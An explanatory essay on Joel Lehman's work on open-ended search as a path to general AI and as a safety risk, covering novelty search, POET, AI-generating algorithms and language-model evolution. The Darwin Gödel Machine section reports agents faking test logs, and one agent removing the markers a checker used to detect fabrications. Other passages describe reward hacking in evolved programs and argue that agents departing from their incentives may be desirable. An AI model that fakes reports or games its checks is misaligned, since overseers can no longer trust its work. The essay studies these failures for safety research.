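# Joel Lehman on open-endedness as a route to general AI and a risk of it

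## Open-ended search and the case for it as a path to general AI

An open-ended process keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without settling on a final answer. Joel Lehman, a machine learning researcher, has spent much of his career on algorithms meant to work this way. He and his co-authors have argued that such algorithms may lead to general AI, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. They have also argued that open-endedness makes what these algorithms produce hard to specify, predict and control. That concern matters more if the case for open-endedness as a path to general AI is strong.

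Lehman earned his doctorate under Kenneth Stanley at the University of Central Florida with the dissertation *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty* (2012). According to Stochastic Labs' profile *Joel Lehman*, he later held a tenure-track job at the IT University of Copenhagen, helped found Uber AI Labs and co-led OpenAI's open-endedness team. When Filan (2025) interviewed him for a podcast in January 2025, he was an independent researcher interested in how AI could go well for people.

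### Searching without a target

Most machine learning is directed search, or ordinary optimization, in which an algorithm improves its score on an objective that describes the wanted result. A designer who wants a walking robot scores each candidate controller by how far the robot travels, keeps the best ones, varies them and repeats. Once the robot walks well enough, there is little reason to keep running the program.

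Open-ended search is any algorithm, evolutionary or not, built to keep searching indefinitely. The model is biological evolution, which has no final goal and has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain, starting from single cells. In Imbue's 2021 podcast interview *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*, Lehman also pointed to art and science, where one discovery tends to lead to further questions. He described the grand ambition as a program that could run for a billion years and still surprise its makers.

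The case for dropping the objective starts from a problem researchers call deception, in which following an objective leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to escape, but it doesn't work. The wearer has to push them together to loosen the trap, which looks like a step backwards. A search that rewards only visible progress never takes that step.

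Their remedy, novelty search, first appeared in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave the full account. The algorithm selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. It works like this:

1. Each candidate, say a neural network that steers a robot, attempts the task, and the program records a short description of its behaviour. In a maze the description can be just the two coordinates of the spot where the robot stopped.
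2. The program compares that description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel in their day. The novelty score of a behaviour x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].
3. The highest scorers reproduce, with small random changes. Any candidate whose score passes a threshold also enters the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground.
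4. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

As an invented example, suppose a robot starts at (2, 0) and must reach a goal at (10, 0). A wall at x = 9 blocks the corridor between them, and the route around it begins with a side passage leading up from the start. Three earlier robots drove down the corridor and stopped at (6, 0), (7, 0) and (8, 0). Of two new robots, A stops at (7.5, 0), in the dead end, and B stops at (2, 3), in the side passage. Directed search scores them by distance to the goal. A is 2.5 units away and B is about 8.5, so A reproduces and B leaves no descendants.

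Novelty search with k = 2 reverses the ranking. A's two nearest neighbours are each 0.5 away, so A scores 0.5. B's are 5 and about 5.8 away, so B scores about 5.4. B's descendants then fill the passage. Once robots have stopped at (2, 3) and (2, 4), another that stops at (2, 3) scores 0.5, while one that reaches (2, 6) scores 2.5. Rewarding robots for stopping somewhere new keeps moving the population along the passage and, with luck, round to the goal.

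Lehman and Stanley's experiments used NEAT, an existing method that evolves small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections to them. They ran it with the same settings while rewarding closeness to the goal, rewarding novelty (with k = 15), or selecting at random. They included random selection to check that novelty search was not just random search. Each maze run was limited to 250,000 evaluations. In a harder task, a simulated two-legged robot whose only sensors were a contact sensor in each foot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Directed search rewarded the distance walked, while novelty search compared robots by where their centre of mass was at each second.

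| Task | Novelty search | Directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 5 solved | 2 solved | – |
| Walking robot, 50 runs | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | – |

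On the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than chance. (Lehman and Stanley give the directed tally as four elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't affect this conclusion.) The same explanation fits the walking result. A robot that starts swinging its legs in a rhythm will usually fall over at first, so directed search tends to discard the rhythm that walking needs. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the directed runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from directed search covered 6.8.

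These results depend on the maze and on how the robot's behaviour is described. When two outer walls were removed, a robot could always do something new by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs, not significantly better than directed search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which lumps together places far apart in the maze, success on the hard maze fell to 11 runs in 40. A description with 200 positions along the route worked about as well as the final position alone. So although the objective plays no part in selection, the designer's knowledge of what matters in a maze still influences the search through the choice of description.

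Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". It has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using directed search to refine its rough solutions.

Stanley and Lehman applied the lesson far beyond robots in a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They had already argued to specialists, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), that searching for a fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often do not look like the goal, so nobody can pick them out in advance. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) repeats two of the book's examples. Microwave ovens came from work on radar, and computers came from vacuum tubes and electricity, not from attempts to build a faster abacus.

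Lehman told Imbue that the crux is whether real problems resemble the deceptive maze, and that he thinks many ambitious ones do. The historical examples give this some support. But Stanley and Lehman chose them knowing how each had turned out, and the radar researchers did have a goal, though it had nothing to do with food. The history seems to favour many people pursuing different goals and borrowing one another's results, rather than people having no goals. Lehman's later algorithms look more like a search with many goals than a search with none.

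### The argument from evolution

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, made the link to general AI explicit. They reason roughly as follows.

- Evolution on Earth is open-ended. Seen as computation, it resembles a single run of a single algorithm that has gone on for billions of years without running dry.
- Human intelligence is one of its products.
- The process may be simpler to write down than the product. A brain has trillions of connections, whereas the ingredients of evolution, such as interaction, selection and reproduction, look few and generic.
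- Nothing obvious ties the process to biology, any more than flight belongs only to birds.

They conclude that open-endedness looks like a promising path to AI, and that AI may even be impossible without it.

These premises fall far short of showing that open-ended search is a prerequisite for general AI, which is a much stronger claim than that it is a promising path. Proving the stronger claim would require showing that every other route fails, and the existence of one route does not show that. The comparison with birds even counts against the claim, because if flight does not need feathers, intelligence may not need anything like evolution.

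The weaker claim holds up better, though evolution supports it less than it seems to. We know of only one run of evolution, and it produced general intelligence. But anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where that happened, so we would see a success whether such runs produce intelligence nearly always or almost never. General intelligence was also rare within that run. Lehman told Imbue that evolution produced plants, bacteria, insects, birds and much else, but that only one branch led to general intelligence.

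A process that is simple to describe may also take too long to run. Exhaustive search is about as simple as a program can be, and Lehman agreed in the same interview that it would eventually get anywhere, but not in any practical amount of time. Evolution did far better, but it still took billions of years and an unknown amount of what would count as computation. It also had a planet to work with, and it is unclear how much of the planet's chemistry and geography a programmer would have to specify along with the algorithm. If they would have to specify a lot, the premise about simplicity is weaker.

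Lehman concedes much of this. He told Imbue that evolution is not very efficient, and that he saw an "outside shot" that something like an evolutionary algorithm would be key to general AI. He thought the probability was not large, but higher than most people would give it. He answers the worry about speed by comparing evolution to a bird and open-endedness to a jet. Machines that copied birds did not get far. Engineers made progress once they had a hypothesis about the core principles of flight, and aircraft could then do things that no bird can, such as carry tons of cargo across an ocean. In the same way, someone who understood what makes evolution creative could build a process that reaches the same results much faster.

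This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on a theory that nobody had, rather than on evolution. By 2017, researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to create lifelike processes in computers, had worked on the puzzle for two or three decades. They built simulated worlds in which digital creatures compete and reproduce. One of these, Alastair Channon's Geb, even passed the most demanding level of a statistical test for open-endedness. Yet Stanley and colleagues admit that observers of such worlds could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but not much more. In their judgement, no algorithm had shown even a hint of nature's inventiveness. They take this as a sign that the problem has been neglected and that a simple answer is still to be found, but one would equally expect these results if the answer were not simple.

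### Creativity as a part of intelligence

Stanley, Lehman and Soros also make an argument that does not rest on evolutionary history. Human minds are partly open-ended. People solve the problems in front of them, but they also invent new ones, play, and make art and music for no further purpose, and over centuries their ideas accumulate into a culture with no single direction. Definitions of intelligence as efficient problem-solving leave this out. If a machine must be open-ended to count as generally intelligent, then open-endedness is a component of general AI as well as a possible way of making it.

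A machine that could only answer questions, and never pose a good one, would seem to lack something that humans have. But this is a point about the finished system, and a designer might get an inventive machine from open-ended search, by training a network on the record of what inventive people have done, or in some other way. The argument is therefore a reason to study open-endedness on any route to general AI, without favouring open-ended search.

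### Inventing problems as well as solutions

Novelty search does not meet the standard that Stanley and colleagues set. They acknowledge that it stops producing anything interesting within days, because a robot can stop in only so many places in a maze and walk in only so many sensible ways. It lacks a supply of new problems. In their example, trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and they made giraffes possible by creating a new way to live, eating leaves high off the ground. The most powerful open-ended system would likewise generate both new challenges and new solutions, with each leading to more of the other.

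Jonathan Brant and Stanley made a start in 2017 with a program that evolves mazes alongside the networks that solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes grow more complex, but the program doesn't reward a network for improving after its first success. It also discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if a network could learn to solve it with a little practice.

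In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley (2019) put open-ended search into practice. In the same year, Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which themselves learn how to produce general AI. POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a two-dimensional obstacle course, seen from the side, and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on it. The list begins with flat ground and a random network, and POET then repeats a loop of three steps.

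When a walker does well on its course, POET copies the course with random changes, such as a wider gap, a higher stump or rougher ground. It keeps the copy only if it is neither too hard nor too easy, meaning that the walker paired with it initially scores between 50 and 300 points. A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. Among the courses that pass, POET favours the least familiar. When the list is full, POET removes the oldest course.

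Each network trains on its own course through directed search towards a local target. The method, called evolution strategies, tries many slightly altered versions of the network and shifts it towards those that scored well.

**Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries each network on the other courses. If one does better than a course's current network, POET replaces the current network with a copy of the better one.

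In one run, POET improved a walker's gait by transferring it between courses. The walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch, which works there but is not the best gait. POET made a version of the course with small stumps and copied the walker there, where it kept stumbling. After several hundred rounds of practice, it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where further practice brought its score to 349. The original walker, given the same amount of computation on flat ground alone, still crouched and reached 309.

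To test whether POET's full method was necessary, Wang and colleagues tried to solve courses it had invented and solved by other means. Direct training from scratch failed badly. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores in five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty and standing still carried none. The researchers then tried a hand-made curriculum that started with flat ground and gradually raised the difficulty to that of the target course, using as much computation as POET had. It often solved the courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but not those in the two harder ones. When they ran POET with transfer switched off, it solved no courses in the hardest class.

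The last of these comparisons is probably the most informative, because both sides were free to invent their own courses. In the other two, the targets came from the set that POET had already solved, which gives POET a head start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. They did show that, with the same training method, a process that collects stepping stones along many paths can learn some skills that a direct approach cannot. This is the same lesson as the deceptive maze, except that here the program generates the problems. It also supports the reading of history as many goals pursued side by side, since every walker in POET always has an objective, although the system as a whole has none.

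However, POET provides only indirect evidence about general AI. The walker's body and the rule for scoring it never change. Gaps and stumps have maximum sizes, so the system can eventually run out of new challenges, and the follow-up study by Wang and colleagues confirmed that it does. They counted how many courses were both new and eventually solved as a run went on. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of the loop.

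In their enhanced version, small neural networks draw the terrain, so in principle any landscape is possible. The program counts a course as new if it changes the ranking of the walkers, a test that would work just as well for problems other than walking. The count was still climbing when the experiment ended after 60,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues still expect it to flatten eventually, because there will be no new landscapes that this walker could physically cross. They attribute the limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Testing that claim would require a domain without such a limit.

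## AI-generating algorithms, language models and the unforeseen

POET generates its own obstacle courses, but people still chose the walker's body, the layout of its neural network and the method that trains it. Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, wanted an algorithm to make nearly all such choices, and *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes how an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) might do so. Clune wrote the proposal alone but credits Stanley and Lehman with inspiring much of the thinking behind it.

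### Learning to build AI

Clune contrasts AI-GAs with the "manual" approach of most AI researchers, who look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as forms of memory, attention and planning. Someone would eventually have to fit the blocks together. Clune thinks this would be extremely hard, because blocks that work well alone can interfere with one another, and a machine with hundreds of them would be very difficult to debug. Fitting them together might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

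An AI-GA would learn the blocks and the way they fit together. The proposal has three pillars:

- The algorithm searches for good architectures, meaning ways of wiring up a neural network. This was already working in 2019, when an architecture from such a search held the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- It learns the learning algorithm. An outer loop trains a network on many tasks and rewards it for picking up each new one quickly, much as evolution shaped brains that learn within a lifetime.
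- It generates the environments in which agents learn, and a useful order for them. Clune calls this the least studied pillar and probably the hardest, and counts POET as a first step.

In an early experiment on generated training material, Clune and co-workers trained one network to produce images from which another would learn to read handwritten digits. People could not recognise anything in the images, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real examples.

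There the researchers knew what they wanted the learner to do, but for general AI it is unclear what the generator's reward should be. An intelligence test would be useless to a search that starts from something like bacteria, since every candidate would score zero. Clune therefore prefers open-ended generation and suggests one possible rule, which would reward an environment if agents from other environments master it faster than beginners would but still have something to learn there. Clune doubts that this or any other idea in the proposal will work without changes.

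Clune makes two main arguments for AI-GAs. The first is that the history of machine learning suggests learned parts replace hand-made ones once there is enough data and computing power. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 a program could learn the entire system, and this worked better. Clune's second argument is that the AI-GA approach is the only one known to work, because evolution has already produced general intelligence.

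The history supports learned architectures better than it supports generated environments. Computer vision researchers still chose the task and labelled the pictures, so the program always had a clear measure of success, which a generator of environments lacks.

The amount of computation required is also a serious objection. Evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and an AI-GA might need far more than anyone can provide. Like Lehman with the comparison to the jet, Clune replies that researchers can copy evolution's core principles without the rest, which should reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. Computing power also keeps growing, and simple methods that can use more of it have tended to win in the long run. The outer search can be wasteful as long as it eventually produces an efficient learner. Clune concedes that the manual path needs less computation,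 and he expects AI-GAs to produce general AI first only with "high uncertainty". Nobody knows how large the saving would be, and growing computing power also helps any other method that can use it, so his reply gives a reason to do the research but little reason to expect it to win.

Clune distinguishes AI-GAs from open-ended algorithms with two examples. An AI-GA could aim to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation, and stop when it succeeds. An open-ended algorithm could keep composing new kinds of music forever without producing general AI.

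Lehman's papers use Clune's idea of AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) sparingly. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) mention AI-GAs when they suggest that learning could still replace more of what researchers design by hand. They also think coping with new kinds of situation may require the open-ended invention of learning algorithms and architectures, but they do not commit to building an AI-GA.

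### Letting a language model propose the mutations

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, found a way to make evolution much more efficient. Researchers had long tried to evolve computer programs, but a random change to a working program nearly always breaks it. Lehman and colleagues replaced the random changes with suggestions from a language model. The model had learned from successive versions of code that programmers stored on GitHub. Given a file and a short description of an edit, it predicted how a programmer would make that edit.

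They first tried this on a small function with up to five bugs. Random mutation never fixed all five at once in 100,000 attempts. The language model, with only 300 million parameters, sometimes fixed all five in a single edit.

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs. Some of the springs expand and contract in a rhythm, which moves the robot. Each robot is the output of a short Python program, and its score is the distance it covers on flat ground. The search, an existing method called MAP-Elites, works as follows:

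1. The program divides robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 niches, or 1,728 in all. It puts one simple hand-written robot into its niche.
2. It picks an occupied niche at random and asks the language model to edit that robot's code, with an instruction such as "Small change to make_walker function".
3. It runs the new code and simulates the robot. If the robot's niche is empty, or the robot beats the one already there, the program keeps it.

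Robots competed only with others of similar build. Lehman and colleagues ran the search three times from each of four starting programs, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Most of the starting programs led to robots in nearly every niche. Training the language model further on its own successful edits made it noticeably better at proposing new ones.

The researchers then used the robots to train a language model to write robot programs. They excluded one starting program, whose robots often relied on chaotic movements that seemed to suit only flat ground, which left about 280,000 examples. Next, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train the model to design a robot for a given terrain. It produced different robots for a low tunnel, bumpy ground and walls on either side. The reinforcement learning stage was fragile, and some training runs failed altogether.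 Still, the team had started with a few barely functional designs and no training data in this domain, and ended with a model that could design robots to order.

The method also seems to work better with larger language models. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) evolved the same kind of robot by showing ordinary code-writing models several existing programs and asking for another. The largest of the three models, with six billion parameters, found better and more varied robots than the smaller ones, and about 30% of its programs produced valid robots.

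Starting the search with a language model removes the need to evolve intelligence from nothing. The model has learned much of what programmers know about changing code, so the search begins with competence that evolution took billions of years to reach. This answers the objection that open-ended search needs too much computation better than waiting for bigger computers does. But it also weakens the link with evolution. If the intelligence comes from a model trained on human work, the search's success shows that open-ended search can extend intelligence obtained in another way, not that it can create intelligence.

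This search wasn't open-ended for long either, because it had only 1,728 niches to fill. To get past such limits, Lehman and colleagues suggest letting agents leave inventions in their world for others to respond to, much as doors led to keys and keys to lock picks. Because programs can describe almost anything, a model that writes them might keep such a process going. The robot experiment did not test this, because the robots never became part of one another's world.

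### The success of directed training

By 2026, directed search had taken AI a long way without any of this. Developers train a large network to predict text, then train it further to produce answers that people prefer or that pass a check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

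These exact lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times moved some horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10%, and the objection depends mostly on the trend.

This is a serious problem for the 2017 suggestion that AI may be impossible without open-endedness. The training text comes from human culture, which is itself open-ended, and a defender could point to this. But it makes open-endedness part of the history of the data and gives developers no reason to build an open-ended algorithm. If, as Clune argued, history favours simple methods that can make use of more computing power, large language models have so far been a better example than open-ended algorithms.

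### Preparing for what nobody can list

In a 2025 paper, Lehman and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They accept that large models are very capable but argue that the models still lack robustness to Knightian uncertainty, which concerns events that nobody can list in advance or give probabilities. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished this uncertainty from measurable risk, such as the chance of drawing a red card. Nobody could have given the probability of the wheel's invention beforehand, because describing the wheel precisely enough would have amounted to inventing it.

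They use "robustness" to mean succeeding, or at least failing gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. Their example from nature is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It had never encountered these waters, yet it spread rapidly and clogged water pipes. They find it hard to imagine a self-driving system trained only in the United States doing equally well in the United Kingdom without further training, although human drivers manage it.

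They trace the difference to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that the world after training will resemble the world during training and that each attempt at a task is separate from the rest. The agent also maximises a discounted sum of rewards, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 as much as one now. Moving γ closer to 1 extends the horizon but makes learning slower and less stable.

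Evolution has no such horizon. Lehman and colleagues attribute its robustness to four conditions that work together:

- Lineages have to persist, sometimes for hundreds of millions of years, and those that cannot cope with change die out.
- Evolution keeps producing new and different organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive.
- When one species adapts, it creates unforeseen situations for others, which test their bets.
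- The search space is open-ended, so evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter". Machine learning mostly relies on "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect as many situations as they can think of, train one system on them and hope that it generalises. They illustrate the danger with an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by size and thickness. If the agent is offered an unknown species that falls between two edible kinds, it may conclude that the mushroom is safe, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar.

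The gap between the usual assumptions and the world is real, but evolution is an awkward model for closing it. Much of evolution's robustness belongs to the process as a whole, not to each organism. Trilobites, an example from the paper, thrived for over 200 million years and then died out. Filtering also means that most bets fail, which is acceptable for mussels but not for cars with passengers. Developers could filter in simulation, but then a person or model has to come up with the tests, which again requires anticipating what might happen. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this problem with training on imagined scenarios. They also say that ordinary evolutionary algorithms do not meet the four conditions, and that to their knowledge no open-endedness research had tackled Knightian uncertainty directly.

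They concede more about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They grant that very broad training data and the ability of large networks to generalise account for much useful behaviour, and that "business-as-usual" situations may not require a special ability to handle the unforeseen. The training data also includes writing about Knightian uncertainty, and general reasoning may help models cope with it. They doubt that this will be enough, and point to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and to ARC, a set of puzzles that test the learning of new skills, though they note that ARC had been hard for language models only "until recently".

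Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw a more moderate lesson from the same argument. They treat optimization and the search for novelty as two processes that drive adaptation. Optimization handles problems that someone can define, while the search for novelty supplies new solutions and goals when the problem is new. On this view, neither the success nor the limits of directed training justify choosing between it and open-ended search.

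For AI safety, Lehman and colleagues recommend that researchers accept that they cannot foresee every change between training and use. Billions of people keep finding new ways to use and attack AI systems, and the systems' own output changes the world they operate in. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, is useful but still depends on anticipating them. Lehman and colleagues would like systems to recognise when a situation is truly new and adapt on the spot. They also warn that many copies of one system can fail together, as when hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same rare weather on the same day. These aims are sensible, but they leave open how to build such a system or how to tell whether it worked.

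### The argument in 2026

One of the paper's examples of fragility quickly became outdated. Lehman and colleagues noted that AI agents fail at long tasks because small errors add up. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. To have the same chance of getting through 27 times as many steps, it must cut the error rate to about 0.04% or learn to recover from its mistakes. METR's time horizons suggest that models have done something like this under ordinary directed training.

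METR's time horizons are weaker evidence of how models handle the unforeseen. The longest are for tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate does not show whether a model fails gracefully the other half of the time. Models did worse where success was harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings fit the view that directed training works best where someone can specify success, although weak judgement on a familiar kind of task is not the same as failing to handle the unforeseen.

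Driverless cars come closer to the paper's concern. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Google's sister company, had designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. Waymo said afterwards that so many requests came in at once that replies were slow and some cars held up traffic. The designers had foreseen a dead traffic light, but the system worked less well when hundreds failed together. This resembles the correlated failure that Lehman and colleagues had described earlier that year. Waymo also said that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, so the failure was far from total.

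The paper's example, a US-trained system driving on British roads, remains untested. London got its first self-driving taxi service in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026), but Uber runs it with cars from Wayve, a British company, and no US system had offered such a service in the UK before then. Herbert (2026), in *Driverless robotaxis hit the streets of London*, called the launch a setback for Waymo, which was interested in expanding into Europe.

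Wayve's cars still carry a human supervisor because their private-hire licences legally require one, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The supervisor's presence is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Britain has a separate permit for driverless services, but nobody had used it when Popa wrote. If a US company opened a service in London, it would probably train and test its cars there first. The service would then show that anticipate-and-train can work in a new country, but it would not demonstrate the unaided transfer that Lehman and colleagues had in mind.

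AI is helping to build AI, though mostly by a different route from the one Clune favoured. Newsroom America reports a METR study from November 2026 which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Capable models there speed up the work of human researchers. This is consistent with Clune's expectation that each path would help the other, but the manual path is coming to depend less on human work.

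The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the original idea. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Clune, described it in a 2025 paper of the same name. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to solve software problems. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps versions that work, even if they are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one.

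After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or without self-modification, improved less. The system is only a partial AI-GA, because people supplied the tasks and it redesigned only the tools and procedures around a fixed language model that directed training had produced.

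Some of the system's agents also faked logs of software tests they had never run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect fabrications.

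## Why open-ended systems are hard to specify and to predict

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across the ground. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that controlled its joints, and its score was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. They scored well because falling is quick. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the program began rewarding movement.

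*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In another, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and it passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

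These are specification problems, in which a system meets the goal its designer wrote down but not the goal the designer had in mind. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls failures like these reward hacking. He distinguishes them from negative side effects, where the system does its job but causes harm that the score doesn't measure, like a robot that breaks a vase on the way to its destination. People also exploit badly chosen incentives. When a French colonial programme in Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying for their tails, people started farming rats.

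The 2018 collection can't show how common such failures are, because its organisers asked for anecdotes and chose the best from 90 submissions. But Lehman suspects that published research understates the problem. Researchers adjust the score until the experiment works, then report only the final version. This trial and error is harmless in a simulation, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but it is a poor way to develop a robot that shares an office with people.

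Sims and the GenProg team each wrote a score for the program to maximise. That is directed search, so their experience doesn't show that open-endedness adds to the danger. In 2019 Lehman thought it unclear whether safety research aimed at ordinary machine learning would apply to AI produced by an open-ended process. He returned to the question a year later with two colleagues from Uber.

### Three levels of goals

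Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which a search can have a goal:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, safety included.
- The explicit incentives are the selection or training pressure in the algorithm itself.
- The agent incentives are what the agents that come out of the search end up pursuing.

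A specification problem is a gap between the ideal objective and what the explicit incentives produce. Another gap can arise in individual agents, because those that learn may pursue something other than what the search selected them for.

Biological evolution shows both gaps. Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as if someone had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence, an ideal objective that they stipulate themselves. The explicit incentives were to survive and reproduce, which have no obvious connection with intelligence, let alone with benefit, yet they led to human beings.

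Humans do not spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. They feel hunger and sexual desire, which encouraged survival and reproduction among their ancestors. These desires stayed much the same when the environment changed. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation, and birth control lets people have sex without having children.

### Setting rules instead of describing a product

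In directed search, the explicit incentives usually translate the ideal objective directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentives are closer to a guess about what conditions will eventually lead to something the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or to an organisation that allocates research funds. A regulator can change a tax but does not decide what companies will invent in response.

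This indirectness makes mistakes harder to correct. Sims could see what was wrong with the score once he had watched his creatures fall over. Suppose instead that a simulated world rewards only survival and, after thousands of generations, contains clever agents that deceive one another. Nobody programmed the deception, so the designer would have to work out which of many conditions had favoured it, and changing that condition might also remove whatever had made the agents clever.

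Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies that want to develop a new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency controls what they work on and what they share. The controlled society would probably progress slowly, while the open one might publish the design of a new weapon. It is unclear where between these extremes a designer should aim, or how to get there.

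### When agents depart from their incentives

Safety researchers usually treat a gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that in open-ended search it may sometimes be desirable. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but gave them desires that only partly match those ends.
2. Humans also acquired reason, which lets them question their desires and build cultures with other aims.
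3. Much of what people value on reflection, such as creativity, justice and love, would disappear as inefficient if society ruthlessly maximised reproduction.
4. So much of what is morally valuable in human life depends on humans having departed from evolution's explicit incentives.
5. The explicit incentives of an open-ended search for AI would also be a crude stand-in for what its designer wants.
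6. It may therefore be good if the resulting agents depart from them too.

The claim about human values is partly right, since a society organised only to maximise births would be bleak. But love and a sense of fairness need not have come from a break with evolution. Parents who loved their children probably raised more of them, and Lehman himself lists moral instincts and empathy among the things that humans evolved. Reason and culture may have then extended these evolved feelings to strangers.

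A more serious difficulty is that humans are using human values to judge their own departure from evolution's incentives. If evolution had had a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, that designer would regard birth control as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this result by stipulating that the aim was beneficial intelligence, which makes humans a success almost by definition. In an AI project, people would be the designers, and the agents might depart from their incentives in a way that seemed excellent to them but was terrible for everyone else.

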